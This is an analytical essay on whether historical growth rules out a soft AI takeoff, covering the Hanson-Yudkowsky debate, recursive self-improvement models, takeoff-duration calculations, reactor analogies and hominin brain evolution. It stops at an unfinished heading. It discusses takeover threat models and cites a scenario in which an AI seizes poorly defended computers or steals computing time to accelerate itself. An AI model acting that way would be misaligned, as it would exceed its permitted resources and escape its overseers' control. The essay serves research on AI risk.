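# Does history to date rule out a soft takeoff of artificial intelligence?

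## What the claim says and what history would have to show

In the literature on artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers call a takeoff soft if it lasts years or decades, so that people can follow it and respond while it is under way, and hard if it lasts hours to weeks. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on a web forum that hosts much of this discussion, counts a takeoff of months as hard too.

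In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism that might make a takeoff fast. He pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. This loop, in which AI improves AI and each gain in ability speeds up the next, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Some writers reserve the term for a program that rewrites its own code. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to the whole range from humans doing nearly all the work of building the next system to AI doing all of it, and he includes loops that quickly fizzle out.

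In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a series of blog posts about how such a loop would run. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's sound effect for a very rapid rise. According to the retrospective *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected a jump within weeks or hours. In a post of 1 December 2008, he wanted to say that history had already ruled out a soft takeoff. This is an unusual claim to make about a future technology, and a useful one because it can be checked against the historical record.

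### The argument of December 2008

The post *Recursive Self-Improvement* sorts the causes of problem-solving into five levels. The object level is the actual problem, such as building a bridge. Knowledge, such as how gravity works, helps solve it. Metaknowledge consists of discoveries about how to make discoveries, and the main examples are science and mathematics. The cognitive level is the machinery that does the thinking, which in humans is neural circuitry that nobody can inspect from within. The metacognitive level is whatever built that machinery, which is natural selection for humans and human programmers for an AI.

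Yudkowsky then read the past as two long experiments, each with a different level held fixed. In the first, natural selection acted on brains. He considered selection an optimiser of roughly constant strength, and a stupid one, since it has no insight and only tries small changes to existing designs. Yet brains improved at a steady or mildly accelerating pace, and he saw no sign in hominid evolution that each step took much longer than the one before. He concluded that the search for better brains had not met diminishing returns, at least up to the human level.

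In the later experiment, human brains worked on knowledge and technology. The brains hardly changed over the last ten thousand years, but what people produced with them grew exponentially or somewhat faster, because knowledge helps people produce more knowledge and farming feeds more inventors. In a postscript, Yudkowsky admitted that he had been careless in calling the growth of knowledge exponential, and he doubted that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all the time before. He remained confident only about growth at the object level, meaning the goods and resources that people reinvest.

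An AI able to rewrite its own thinking would join the two ends of this chain, because its work at the object level could also change its metacognitive level. Suppose someone asks it to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This would be like any other programming job, except that the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm. If it succeeds, it can install the new one and think better at the next job. No human inventor has been in that position, since inventing science does nothing to the inventor's neurons.

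Yudkowsky used a bond to show what such a connection does to a growth curve. If the bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the interest, the total received rises in a straight line, y = m·t. If the owner instead uses each payment to buy more of the same bond, the rate of gain depends on the amount already gained, dy/dt = m·y, and the total grows exponentially, as with compound interest. The example is meant to illustrate only that growth curves from before a system's gains feed back into its growth are a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving such equations.

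Yudkowsky expected one of two extremes to follow. In the first, improvement soon stops. An optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) can be applied to itself, gains perhaps 50% in speed, and never improves again. EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, managed a few rounds of improvement and then stalled. In the second, an AI is strong enough for each improvement to make further ones possible, and its capability grows explosively. A rise lasting years or decades would fall between these extremes and require "exactly the right law of diminishing returns". Yudkowsky called the set of growth laws that would produce such a rise the soft-takeoff keyhole, and he thought it was extremely narrow.

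Yudkowsky had reached this conclusion ten years before he argued for it this way. In a message to Hanson on a futurist mailing list, headed *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that for a self-improving AI "either the going is easy or the going is very hard". Hanson asked where such conclusions could come from, if not from other cases of growing intelligence. He read those cases as showing that people find the easy big wins first, that big wins are rare, and that most growth is an accumulation of small improvements across a whole society. Yudkowsky replied that the same record was one of breakthroughs and bottlenecks, with evolution standing still for ages and then leaping. In 2008 he described natural selection's trajectory as "pretty smooth" and drew the same conclusion. He had somewhat different timescales in mind, so the two descriptions don't flatly contradict each other.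 Still, since he kept the conclusion when his description of the evidence changed, it probably owes more to the idea of a self-improving loop than to the evidence.

### Unlikely, or ruled out

The claim is more hedged than its reputation suggests. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky wrote, "I even want to say" that curves of the kind needed to hit the keyhole are "ruled out by observed history to date". He then named two "small conceivable loopholes". The curves might all change drastically just past the part we know about, in precisely the way that would give a result on the human scale. Or insightful design of minds might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution met accelerating ones.

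He plainly thought little of either. A day later, in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he compared the second to a fairy tale. He argued that anyone proposing it must also arrange every bump so that the rise stays gentle through each change of hardware, and must explain why intelligent design should run out of easy wins near the human level instead of far above it. The objection about the human level is a good one. The objection about bumps is weaker, because a bumpy rise that takes ten years is as soft as a smooth one. Diminishing returns to deliberate research are also plausible. Hanson's point that easy wins come first was an ordinary observation about invention, and one can try to measure whether it holds for research on AI.

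The claim that a soft takeoff is unlikely needs different support from the stronger claim that the evidence rules it out. *Hard Takeoff* makes only the weaker claim, calling a soft takeoff "unlikely", and Yudkowsky's case for it needs hardly any history. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (2008), he argued that years and decades are special only to creatures who live at our speed. They cover a tiny part of the scale from the shortest meaningful time in physics to the age of the universe, so an AI that takes off at all would probably do so in "less than a week or more than a century". He called this a naive version of the argument. It also assumes that the duration is effectively drawn at random from that scale, which is doubtful for a process that human engineers start, supply and pay for.

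Phil Goetz, who commented on several of the posts, saw a difficulty in the weaker claim as well. Yudkowsky had said in *Hard Takeoff* that no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively. Goetz asked how, in that case, Yudkowsky could say that it might take an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit the Earth. The distinction is fair, but astronomers can estimate the keyhole because they know the law of gravitation, and nobody had a comparable law for self-improving programs. The anonymous wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* contrasts Yudkowsky's passages with the remark that mathematical models of takeoff typically produce a soft one, and leaves the conflict unresolved.

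By 2013 Yudkowsky was writing more cautiously. His technical report from that year, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, allows for a period in which an AI is already improving itself but is not yet superintelligent, and says this could last "months or years" or else "days or seconds". A period of years would be a soft takeoff by any usual definition. He expected the slow cases not to matter because, even if a given AI needed centuries, some later project on a faster path would overtake it. This argument depends on the number of projects and doesn't use the history of brains and technology. The same report recommends that each side write down its growth curves and state which underlying models it thinks past observations falsify. The 2008 post does neither, but both are needed to show that history has "ruled out" a soft takeoff.

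### The climb and what comes after

Another of Goetz's objections changes what the historical record has to establish. In a comment on *Hard Takeoff*, he wrote that an AI initially moves at the human timescale, with people doing all the work of improving it, possibly for many years, until it reaches very high intelligence. Even then, he added, it depends for a time on the human economy to build its parts. He questioned the trajectory only for "the first year or decade". Later in the debate, in a comment on *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, he complained that the two sides were talking past each other. He kept saying that the climb to the first AI of genius level might go at a human pace, and Yudkowsky kept replying with a compatible claim, that progress must eventually become much faster.

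Yudkowsky's account concedes much of this. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he called a newly built AI "a baby" that would stop progressing at once if left to improve itself, so its makers have to advance it through ordinary human research, with no benefit from recursion. He expected the real explosion when the AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook, and he guessed that this ability would appear at about the human level. He and Goetz agree that human researchers set the pace until then.

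They differ over how sharp the threshold is. If an AI goes from useless to fully competent at AI research in one step, the feedback loop closes all at once. If it takes over the work piece by piece, first writing some of the code, then running some of the experiments, the feedback starts weak and strengthens, and for a good while progress comes from both humans and machines. Ord's broad definition of recursive self-improvement covers that mixed period, but the 2008 folding argument leaves it out. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* inferred that people might have years or decades of warning if the explosion doesn't start until an AI can rewrite the textbook.

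AI's progress up to human level and its progress beyond that level may happen at different speeds. The dates at which machines reached successive levels of human performance provide a record of the first speed. Until AI passes human level, the second can only be inferred from other processes. Human level is also a range, from an ordinary practitioner to the best in the world, and it can be wide. If an AI doing research took ten years to cross that range, the takeoff would be soft even if everything after that took a week. A defender of the strong claim has to rule out this case too, and an argument about how fast progress eventually becomes cannot do that.

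Yudkowsky gave a reason to think that a slow stretch would be cut short. In *Hard Takeoff*, he imagined an AI whose planned improvements to itself would take fifty years. It could take over poorly defended computers on the Internet, or rent many more, and so speed up without any new insight. He supposed that ten thousand times the computing power might make such an AI only ten times faster at improving itself. The fifty years would then shrink to five, which is still slow enough to watch. He relied on compounding to shorten the time further, since each later improvement would also run on all the new hardware. Whether compounding would do so depends, once more, on returns, and on how much idle or rentable computing power the AI would find.

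### What the record would have to contain

For history to exclude a soft takeoff, three things would have to be in the record.

History would have to show that the returns to self-improvement lie clearly away from the break-even value. Ord sets out a common model of the loop, dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the AI's capability, k is a constant, and the exponent p is the strength of the feedback. At p = 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress, and growth is exponential. Below 1, growth is slower than exponential. Above 1, it is hyperbolic, which means that the growth rate rises with capability and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, though no one expects a real machine to follow it that far. Economists call p = 1 a knife-edge, because an exponent picked at random would almost never equal exactly 1. A takeoff lasting years only requires p to be near 1, so the claim depends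 on how wide that range is. The 2008 post does not estimate p. It gives the shapes of two old curves, neither of them from a process in which the product did the research. Later authors have tried to estimate the exponent from data. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from such evidence that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. This is an important finding, but it falls far short of showing that the feedback must overcome them.

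The starting rate, meaning the yearly proportional growth in capability when AI takes over its own improvement, would also have to be independent of the pace of human progress. If human researchers have improved the AI up to that moment, the loop presumably starts at about the speed they had reached, and even strong feedback needs time to change that speed much. The time an AI takes to produce a better AI matters for the same reason. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes a case that illustrates this, although Yudkowsky used it for another purpose. In the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, at Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would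 have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. An AI loop that has to wait for long training runs, experiments or new chip factories is also subject to delays, while one that can improve by editing its software may have very little delay. We cannot learn from fossils or economic statistics which kind of loop an AI will have.

Finally, we would need grounds for extending the old curves past the point where the researchers change. This is awkward for Yudkowsky, who repeatedly warned against extending them. When Hanson answered *Recursive Self-Improvement* by saying that growth had opened up new channels of growth before, Yudkowsky compared such reasoning to applying the law for a compressed gas after the gas has become a black hole. But if we can learn so little from the old curves about a world with the loop in it, we can hardly use them to rule out a soft takeoff in that world.

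His solution, developed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, was to model what produces the curves. He borrowed the approach from the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that an observed relation between inflation and unemployment would shift once policy-makers tried to exploit it, so economists should model the underlying behaviour. Applied to research, this means separating how hard the next improvement is from how able the researchers are. If difficulty rose steeply enough to stop a self-improving AI, it should also have held human engineers, with their unchanging brains, to less than exponential progress in computing, and it did not. This is a real argument from history, but it has two gaps. First, it treats the engineers as a fixed quantity, when their numbers and budgets grew enormously over the same decades. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* itself mentions that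 Intel's research effort rose exponentially. Second, it is evidence only against progress levelling off. Progress several times faster than anything humans managed would be consistent with the argument and could still take years to pass through the human level.

Choosing which curve to extend is another problem. The same report lists a dozen records that might be relevant, including chess programs, computer chips, brain size, scientific papers and world output. Some show exponential returns, some linear and some worse, and Yudkowsky concluded that no single growth law covers them. Hanson preferred a comparison with the arrival of farming and industry. One of his estimates has a new economy doubling every week to a month, and another has it doubling every month to a year. Anyone who wants to extend one of these records to AI research has to explain why they chose it and what in it would stay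 the same once machines were doing the work.

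## The mathematics: which growth curves pass slowly through the human level

Yudkowsky's soft-takeoff keyhole is a claim about equations as well as history. If nearly every plausible growth law either stalls or passes through the human level quickly, a rough historical record might be enough to rule out the few that pass through slowly. The record would have to be far more precise if many ordinary laws take years to get through. We can largely determine which is true with a few lines of algebra, using the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p.

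### Solving the growth equation

Suppose capability is A₀ when AI takes over its own improvement. The starting rate is then g = kA₀^(p − 1). If it stayed constant, a starting rate of 1 per year would double capability every 8.3 months.

Collecting the A terms on one side and integrating gives the solutions. At p = 1 capability grows exponentially, A = A₀e^(gt), and every doubling takes the same time. For any other exponent,

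A = A₀[1 + (1 − p)gt]^(1/(1 − p)).

When p is below 1, the formula gives a power of time, which is a straight line at p = 0 and a parabola at p = 0.5. Growth never stops, but the proportional growth rate keeps falling. When p is above 1, the term in brackets shrinks to zero at t = 1/((p − 1)g), where the formula gives an infinite value. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Before then, each doubling takes a fixed fraction, 2^(1 − p), of the time the previous one took.

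A takeoff covers a finite rise, so what matters here is the time T that capability needs to grow by some factor M. Setting A = M·A₀ gives

T = (1 − M^(1 − p)) / ((p − 1)g), or T = ln(M)/g at p = 1.

The table gives T for a thousandfold rise, an arbitrary but convenient figure for going from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

| Exponent p | T at g = 1 per year | T at g = 100 per year |
|---|---|---|
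| 0.5 | 61 years | 7.3 months |
| 0.8 | 15 years | 54 days |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 25 days |
| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 14 days |
| 1.5 | 1.9 years | 7 days |
| 2 | 1.0 year | 3.6 days |

Each time in the last column is a hundredth of the one beside it, because g appears in the formula only as a divisor. The starting rate therefore matters as much as the exponent, though the 2008 argument is almost entirely about the exponent.

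If a takeoff counts as soft when it lasts between one and thirty years, then at g = 1 any exponent from about 0.64 to 2 produces one, a range that includes both markedly diminishing and markedly accelerating returns. At g = 100 the exponent has to lie between about −0.2 and 0.4, so returns must diminish steeply. Exponential growth, which has an exponent of 1, then takes only 25 days, which is too fast. At g = 0.1 the range runs from about 1.3 to 11, and exponential growth takes 69 years, which is too slow. Exponential growth is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a soft takeoff. The exponents that produce one depend on the starting rate, and how demanding this condition is depends on how much is already known about that rate.

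The range of exponents also depends on the size of the rise. At g = 100 it is about 0.47 to 0.77 for a millionfold rise, half as wide as for a thousandfold one. For a small rise the exponent matters much less. At g = 1 the first doubling takes ten months at p = 0.5 and six months at p = 2. If the best researcher in the world scores only about twice as high as an ordinary one on the chosen scale, the starting rate nearly determines how long an AI takes to get from one level to the other.

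Growth "on the chosen scale" is hard to interpret because intelligence has no known natural unit, a problem Ord discusses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. The exponent p also depends on the scale. If one researcher measures capability by A and another by A², a process with p = 1.4 for the first has p = 1.2 for the second. The second also finds twice the starting rate and the square of M. These three changes cancel, so both get the same T. The duration therefore doesn't depend on the scale, but the distance between p and 1 partly does. An argument that p would have to be "very close to 1" has no definite meaning until someone says what A measures.

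### Where the exponent comes from

Most recent work derives the exponent from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the growth of ideas, dA/dt = δL^λ·A^(1 − β). Here A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The parameter λ is normally at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The parameter β is above 0, because people find the easier ideas first. With a fixed number of researchers, the stock of ideas grows more slowly than exponentially.

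AI changes the result by changing L. Suppose AI can do research as well as a person, and let A measure how efficiently it uses computing power. The number of AI researchers is then the available computing power C multiplied by A. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation, as Ord does, gives dA/dt = δC^λ·A^(1 + λ − β). If C is constant, this is the growth equation again with p = 1 + λ − β, so p is above 1 when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when λ/β exceeds 1. Economists call this ratio the returns to research and write it r. Ord uses r for the exponent p instead, so his values of r can't be compared directly with theirs, although the threshold is 1 for both.

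In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) averaged historical estimates for three areas of AI research and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes p equal to 1.39. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the recent pace of software improvement. Each later doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before, and after 17 months the growth rate has risen more than tenfold. Jones's model does not allow a λ above 1, so these figures are better as an illustration than as a measurement.

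Extending the same calculation by one doubling gives a thousandfold rise in just under a year and a half. So a curve with accelerating returns, heading for a singularity, can start from a realistic rate and still fall inside the human-timescale window. But the first tenfold gain takes about eleven months, the second under five, and the third about two. People would have most of a year to watch AI pass through the first part of the climb and very little time to respond to the last. Whether this counts as a soft takeoff depends on where in the climb the human level lies.

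Yudkowsky produced a similar curve himself. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he imagined that Intel's engineers were software running on the chips they designed. Human engineers had been doubling chip speed every eighteen months. The software engineers' first doubling would also take eighteen months, but they would then work twice as fast and finish the next in nine, and each later doubling would take half as long as the one before. This is the growth equation with p = 2. Yudkowsky used the case to show how sharply feedback can bend a curve, and he stressed that it was unrealistic, partly because it makes minds faster without making them smarter. Even so, the intervals add up to three years before the formula reaches infinity, because the loop starts at the pace of human engineers.

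A model with a single exponent may be too simple. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the efficiency with which it does them, and finds that the slower of the two determines whether growth accelerates. The paper's central estimate for the returns to efficiency is 1.07, very near the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

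### The case for a narrow keyhole

The knife-edge argument is correct about the distant future of the curve. Since p will almost certainly not be exactly 1, growth will eventually either fall behind every exponential or run towards a singularity. But the argument doesn't carry over to the time spent near the human level. In the table, at g = 1, exponents of 0.8 and 1.2 lead to opposite long-run outcomes, yet they give passages of 15 years and 3.7 years, both of which are soft.

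A better argument for the keyhole is that g would jump when machines took over. Yudkowsky's posts compare neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors running at 2 billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million. If AI researchers worked that much faster than human ones, and nothing else held them back, a starting rate of 1 per year would become ten million per year. Exponential growth at that rate would raise capability a thousandfold in 22 seconds. For the same rise to take one to thirty years, p would have to lie between about −1.5 and −2, so that every gain in capability sharply slowed further progress. Anyone who starts from rates like these will naturally think that a soft takeoff needs an oddly exact law of diminishing returns.

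The weak point is the condition that nothing else holds the researchers back. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work went on at its old speed, research as a whole could go at most ten times faster, however fast the rest became, and if a hundredth did, at most a hundred times faster. Faster thinking would not speed up some parts of AI research, such as running experiments and training, the long computation that produces a new model. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can now take three months or more. Assuming a starting rate of 100 per year, at which capability would double every two and a half days, therefore means assuming that AI has already removed or worked around most such obstacles.

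Yudkowsky's other argument, that a takeoff would probably last less than a week or more than a century, does not use the growth equation. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he called it an antiprediction, a forecast that sounds bold only because people pay too much attention to a small part of the possibilities. His example was a man who said his chances in a new lottery were "fifty-fifty" because he would either win or not. The man should have spread his belief evenly over all the possible draws, so telling him "You won't win" takes no special knowledge, even though it sounds like a confident prediction.

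He got the figures of a week and a century by counting the operations an AI running on 2 GHz processors would perform in sequence. At that speed, 10^15 operations take about six days and 10^19 take about 160 years, and he didn't consider the range between them a wide target.

How small the target looks depends on where the scale begins. Yudkowsky's scale, which starts at the Planck time (the shortest meaningful time in physics), has about 61 powers of ten, and the band he excluded covers four of them, or under 7%. But no AI could improve itself in a Planck time, when a single tick of its processor lasts more than 10^33 times as long. If the scale starts at one second, it has about 18 powers of ten, and the same four make up 22%. If slow takeoffs also drop out because faster projects overtake them, the band covers four of the roughly ten powers that remain. The probability of a duration between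 a week and a century and a half has gone from 7% to about 40%, and nothing in the argument has changed except the ends of the ruler. (The window of one to thirty years is only part of that band, so its own share is smaller, but it rises and falls in the same way.)

Nothing makes every power of ten equally likely for the length of a takeoff, whereas a lottery's possible draws are known and its machine is built to make them equally likely. Present practice even counts against the antiprediction. In three months, the length of a training run today, a processor running at 2 GHz goes through about 1.6 × 10^16 cycles. A takeoff that included a single such run would therefore fall inside the band that Yudkowsky considered an unlikely target.

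In the growth equation, the antiprediction is a claim about g. For any fixed exponent, T is inversely proportional to g, so spreading belief evenly over the powers of ten in T means spreading it evenly over the powers of ten in g. One early reader objected that in Yudkowsky's equation for reinvested gains, dy/dt = m·y, the constant m can take any value and no value marks a boundary between fast and slow, so the equation can't be used to predict speed until someone estimates m. Yudkowsky recognised the constant's effect. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he describes an investor who puts 0.1% of all earnings into bonds, which creates a real feedback loop, but one so weak that its effects take a long time to appear. He expected any stronger loop to overtake it. That may be true, but it is a reason to look at the fastest loop available, and m would still have to be estimated for that loop.

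### The same knife-edge with the opposite conclusion

In 2018 a contributor to LessWrong used a toy model to argue that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. In the model, an AI does research at a rate equal to its intelligence I, and I = R^(1 − ε), where R is all the research done so far. When ε = 0, each new piece of research adds as much intelligence as the last, and returns diminish faster as ε rises.

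Since R grows at the rate I, the model reduces to dR/dt = R^(1 − ε), which is the growth equation with p = 1 − ε. Starting from R = 1, intelligence follows I = (1 + εt)^((1 − ε)/ε). It grows as the square of time at ε = 1/3 and linearly at ε = 1/2. The contributor also tried a harsher rule, in which intelligence was the logarithm of research, and intelligence was still below 17 after a million time steps. Only ε = 0 produced an exponential, so the contributor concluded that an intelligence explosion requires AI research to be one of the rare tasks with no diminishing returns. The contributor added in a postscript that a negative ε would give a singularity.

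Yudkowsky saw in 2008 that exactly exponential growth was improbable, and he expected either a stall or an explosion. The contributor's model covers only one side of this knife-edge, because it takes constant returns as the most favourable case worth considering and so yields growth slower than exponential. Readers objected that a clever programming trick often makes a system, say, 10% more efficient instead of adding a fixed amount, and that gains that multiply in this way can easily put ε below zero. The contributor accepted that this was more plausible than the post had allowed. The sign of ε has to be measured, because the model does not determine it.

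The model also leaves out the starting rate, because it fixes the rate at one per time step without specifying how long a step lasts. With ε = 0.1, returns diminish and growth is polynomial, yet intelligence passes 1,000 after about 11.5 steps, compared with 6.9 for exponential growth. That takes eleven and a half years if a step is a year, but less than two weeks if a step is a day. Growth that is slower than exponential in the very long run can therefore still pass quickly through the human level.

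### Faster than exponential without a singularity

The growth equation allows only a power of A on its right-hand side. Ord considered the general case, dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function. Each small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach any level is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to that level. A singularity occurs when this integral stays finite as the upper level goes to infinity. If f is a power of A, all faster-than-exponential growth leads to a singularity. Some other functions give faster-than-exponential growth without one. The simplest is f(A) = A·log(A), for which Ord obtains A = A₀^(e^t), a double exponential. Its growth rate rises forever but is finite at every date.

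He suggests that this law might hold if each AI researcher's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of A, the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. He thinks either of the two drags in Jones's equation could easily push a real process out of this narrow range.

For takeoff speed, whether a curve ever reaches infinity matters little over a finite range. If A starts at 10 and grows by the A·log(A) law, with a starting rate of 1 per year, a thousandfold rise takes 3.2 years, which lies between the table's figures for p = 1.2 and p = 1.5. Those two curves reach infinity soon afterwards, but the A·log(A) curve never does. Ord also mentions monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. If that pattern continued there would be no singularity, though many people would take it for the beginning of a hyperbola. Capability would pass a thousand times its starting value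 in the fourteenth month, so this accelerating curve also ends up just inside the window.

Ord concludes from this that whether a process has a singularity depends on f(A) over its whole range, because stronger growth in one stretch can make up for weak growth in another. Measurements over a limited stretch therefore can't confirm or rule out an explosion unless one assumes a form for f. He still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. The duration of a takeoff is easier to estimate than whether it ends in a singularity, since the duration depends on f only between the starting level and M times that level. But the old records all come from below the starting level, so using them means assuming that f keeps its form when AI takes over.

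### Generation time

A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each gain fed back into research instantly. Real AI systems improve in steps, because a person or an AI has to design a change, train or modify the system, and test it before the result can help with the next change. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear reactions.

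Suppose that AI improves in discrete generations, each raising capability from A to A + f(A). However fast f grows, capability is finite after any finite number of generations. Even f(A) = A², which would give a hyperbola in continuous time, gives only a double exponential here. A singularity therefore needs infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero, and do so quickly enough. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If each generation takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a finite period. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the gains in capability have an infinite one.

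Even small gains can produce a singularity if the turns shorten quickly enough. In one of his examples, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A, and there is a singularity. In another, the nth turn takes slightly longer, 1/n, and there is no singularity even though each turn multiplies A by 2^A.

No one expects a real generation time to reach zero. Ord lists loops that take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines; months, such as improving the main training process; and seconds, such as rewriting the software tools around a model. He expects each kind of loop to have a minimum time. If every turn improves capability by a constant proportion, an explosion would begin as exponential growth at the speed of human research, accelerate while AI shortens the generation time, settle into a faster exponential when the generation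 time reaches its minimum, and finally level off at some limit.

The floor also limits takeoff speed. If each generation is twice as capable as the last, a thousandfold rise takes ten generations, which is two and a half years at three months each or ten days at one day each. If each generation is ten times as capable, the rise takes three generations, or nine months at three months each. With three-month generations, a takeoff lasting a few weeks would require the whole rise to come in a single step. A hard takeoff thus requires either an enormous jump from one training run or a way of improving AI that avoids long training runs. Chan and colleagues mention two possible ways to avoid them, improving an existing model repeatedly after its main training and making training itself more efficient, but consider it unclear how far either can go. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay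 a technological singularity* adds another parameter to the feedback loop, the extent to which extra researchers can usefully work at the same time.

Neither a fixed floor nor the lack of a singularity guarantees a soft takeoff. Ord points out that AI might make research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve. A climb that would have taken human researchers thirty years would then take three, which is soft, but one that would have taken them five years would take six months.

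### Fast and slow loops in the same process

The Chicago reactor of 1942 shows how strongly generation time can control growth. Delayed neutrons held it to one doubling every two minutes. At its multiplication factor of 1.0006 new neutrons for each old one, the count took about 1,155 generations to double, so an average generation lasted about a tenth of a second. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, let the reaction run for 28 minutes, enough for fourteen doublings, and then shut it down. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same factor, a generation would have taken less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and the fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

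Yudkowsky used the reactor to introduce the idea of returns on reinvestment, and said explicitly that he was not arguing by analogy. Uranium is indeed no evidence about AI, but the example is still useful as mathematics. The self-sustaining chain reaction ran slowly enough for people to control it by hand because a small part of the loop was slow. The example also shows how little protection a slow part can give. Without the delayed neutrons, the multiplication factor was 0.9946, so the fast part of the loop could not sustain itself. Raising the overall factor by a little over half a percent would have brought the fast part to 1, and beyond that point the reaction could have grown without the delayed neutrons.

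This gives the keyhole argument a form that does not depend on p being exactly 1. AI research also mixes fast loops with slow ones. A takeoff stays at the pace of the slow loops, such as training runs and chip factories, only as long as the fast ones cannot sustain growth on their own. If an AI that rewrites its own tools and code can gain enough from each round to sustain the next, the pace could shift from months to hours even if the slow loops did not speed up. In the hard-takeoff case that Yudkowsky describes alongside the reactor example, an AI improves quickly by rewriting its software and by buying or stealing time on existing computers, without first building chip factories. Ord thinks the very fast loops would soon stop yielding gains, because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. A fixed model that keeps redesigning the tools around it might gain something,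 but he finds it very unlikely to take off unless the model itself changes.

Fermi knew whether his reactor was above or below the critical point because he understood its atoms well enough to calculate the effect of each layer of uranium. The corresponding quantity for AI research is how much progress could continue without the slow steps. Chan and colleagues report no direct evidence on how far such steps would hold back an explosion.

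## The fossil record: how quickly natural selection produced human intelligence

The evolution of the human brain is the only known case in which a process that started far below human intelligence reached it. In 2008, Yudkowsky used this case to argue that better minds did not become much harder to find as brains approached the human level. If he was right, a steep rise in difficulty just past that level is less likely to slow a takeoff. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* sets out the premise in detail and answers several objections to it.

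### Signs that improvement did not get harder

The simplest evidence is the spacing of three hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky puts about 3.2 million years between the small-brained *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If improvements had become ten times harder to find, the later interval should have been much longer than the earlier one. He admits that the three species are arbitrary markers and that nobody has measured the cognitive improvement between them, but argues that tools, campfires, throats suited to speech and brain sizes all seem to change at a steady or slightly increasing pace.

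He also cites humans' lack of rivals as evidence that returns did not diminish steeply. If complex grammar had been far harder to evolve than a simple protolanguage, chimpanzees should have reached protolanguage while our ancestors were still evolving grammar. Instead, one species is far ahead of all others in intelligence, whereas many species are poisonous and none dominates the rest in that trait.

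This evidence is weaker than it looks. Our species did have near-equals, including Neanderthals, whose brains may have been larger than ours. They show that our lead is recent, though they aren't an example of an unrelated lineage catching up, because they were close relatives who inherited most of the same improvements. The first species to develop science would also probably have no intellectual equals, whatever the returns to evolution were, because culture can spread across a planet in a small fraction of the time chimpanzees would need to evolve speech.

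Anatomically, the human brain has a larger prefrontal cortex than the chimpanzee's and presumably many small adjustments, but no major new organ. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky argued that because humans are so much more powerful than chimpanzees despite having such similar brains, power must rise steeply with small changes in brain design.

Yudkowsky's most careful argument concerns energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were of little benefit, selection should shrink the brain and use the saved energy elsewhere. Hominin brains grew instead, so extra brain tissue must have produced extra thinking, and that thinking must have been worth the energy it used. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, for example, people may use so much more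 of it that they spend more in total. Yudkowsky notes that we can infer very little from this about the size of the returns. But it is evidence against the extreme theory that every step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, since human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains.

### What a mutation has to be worth

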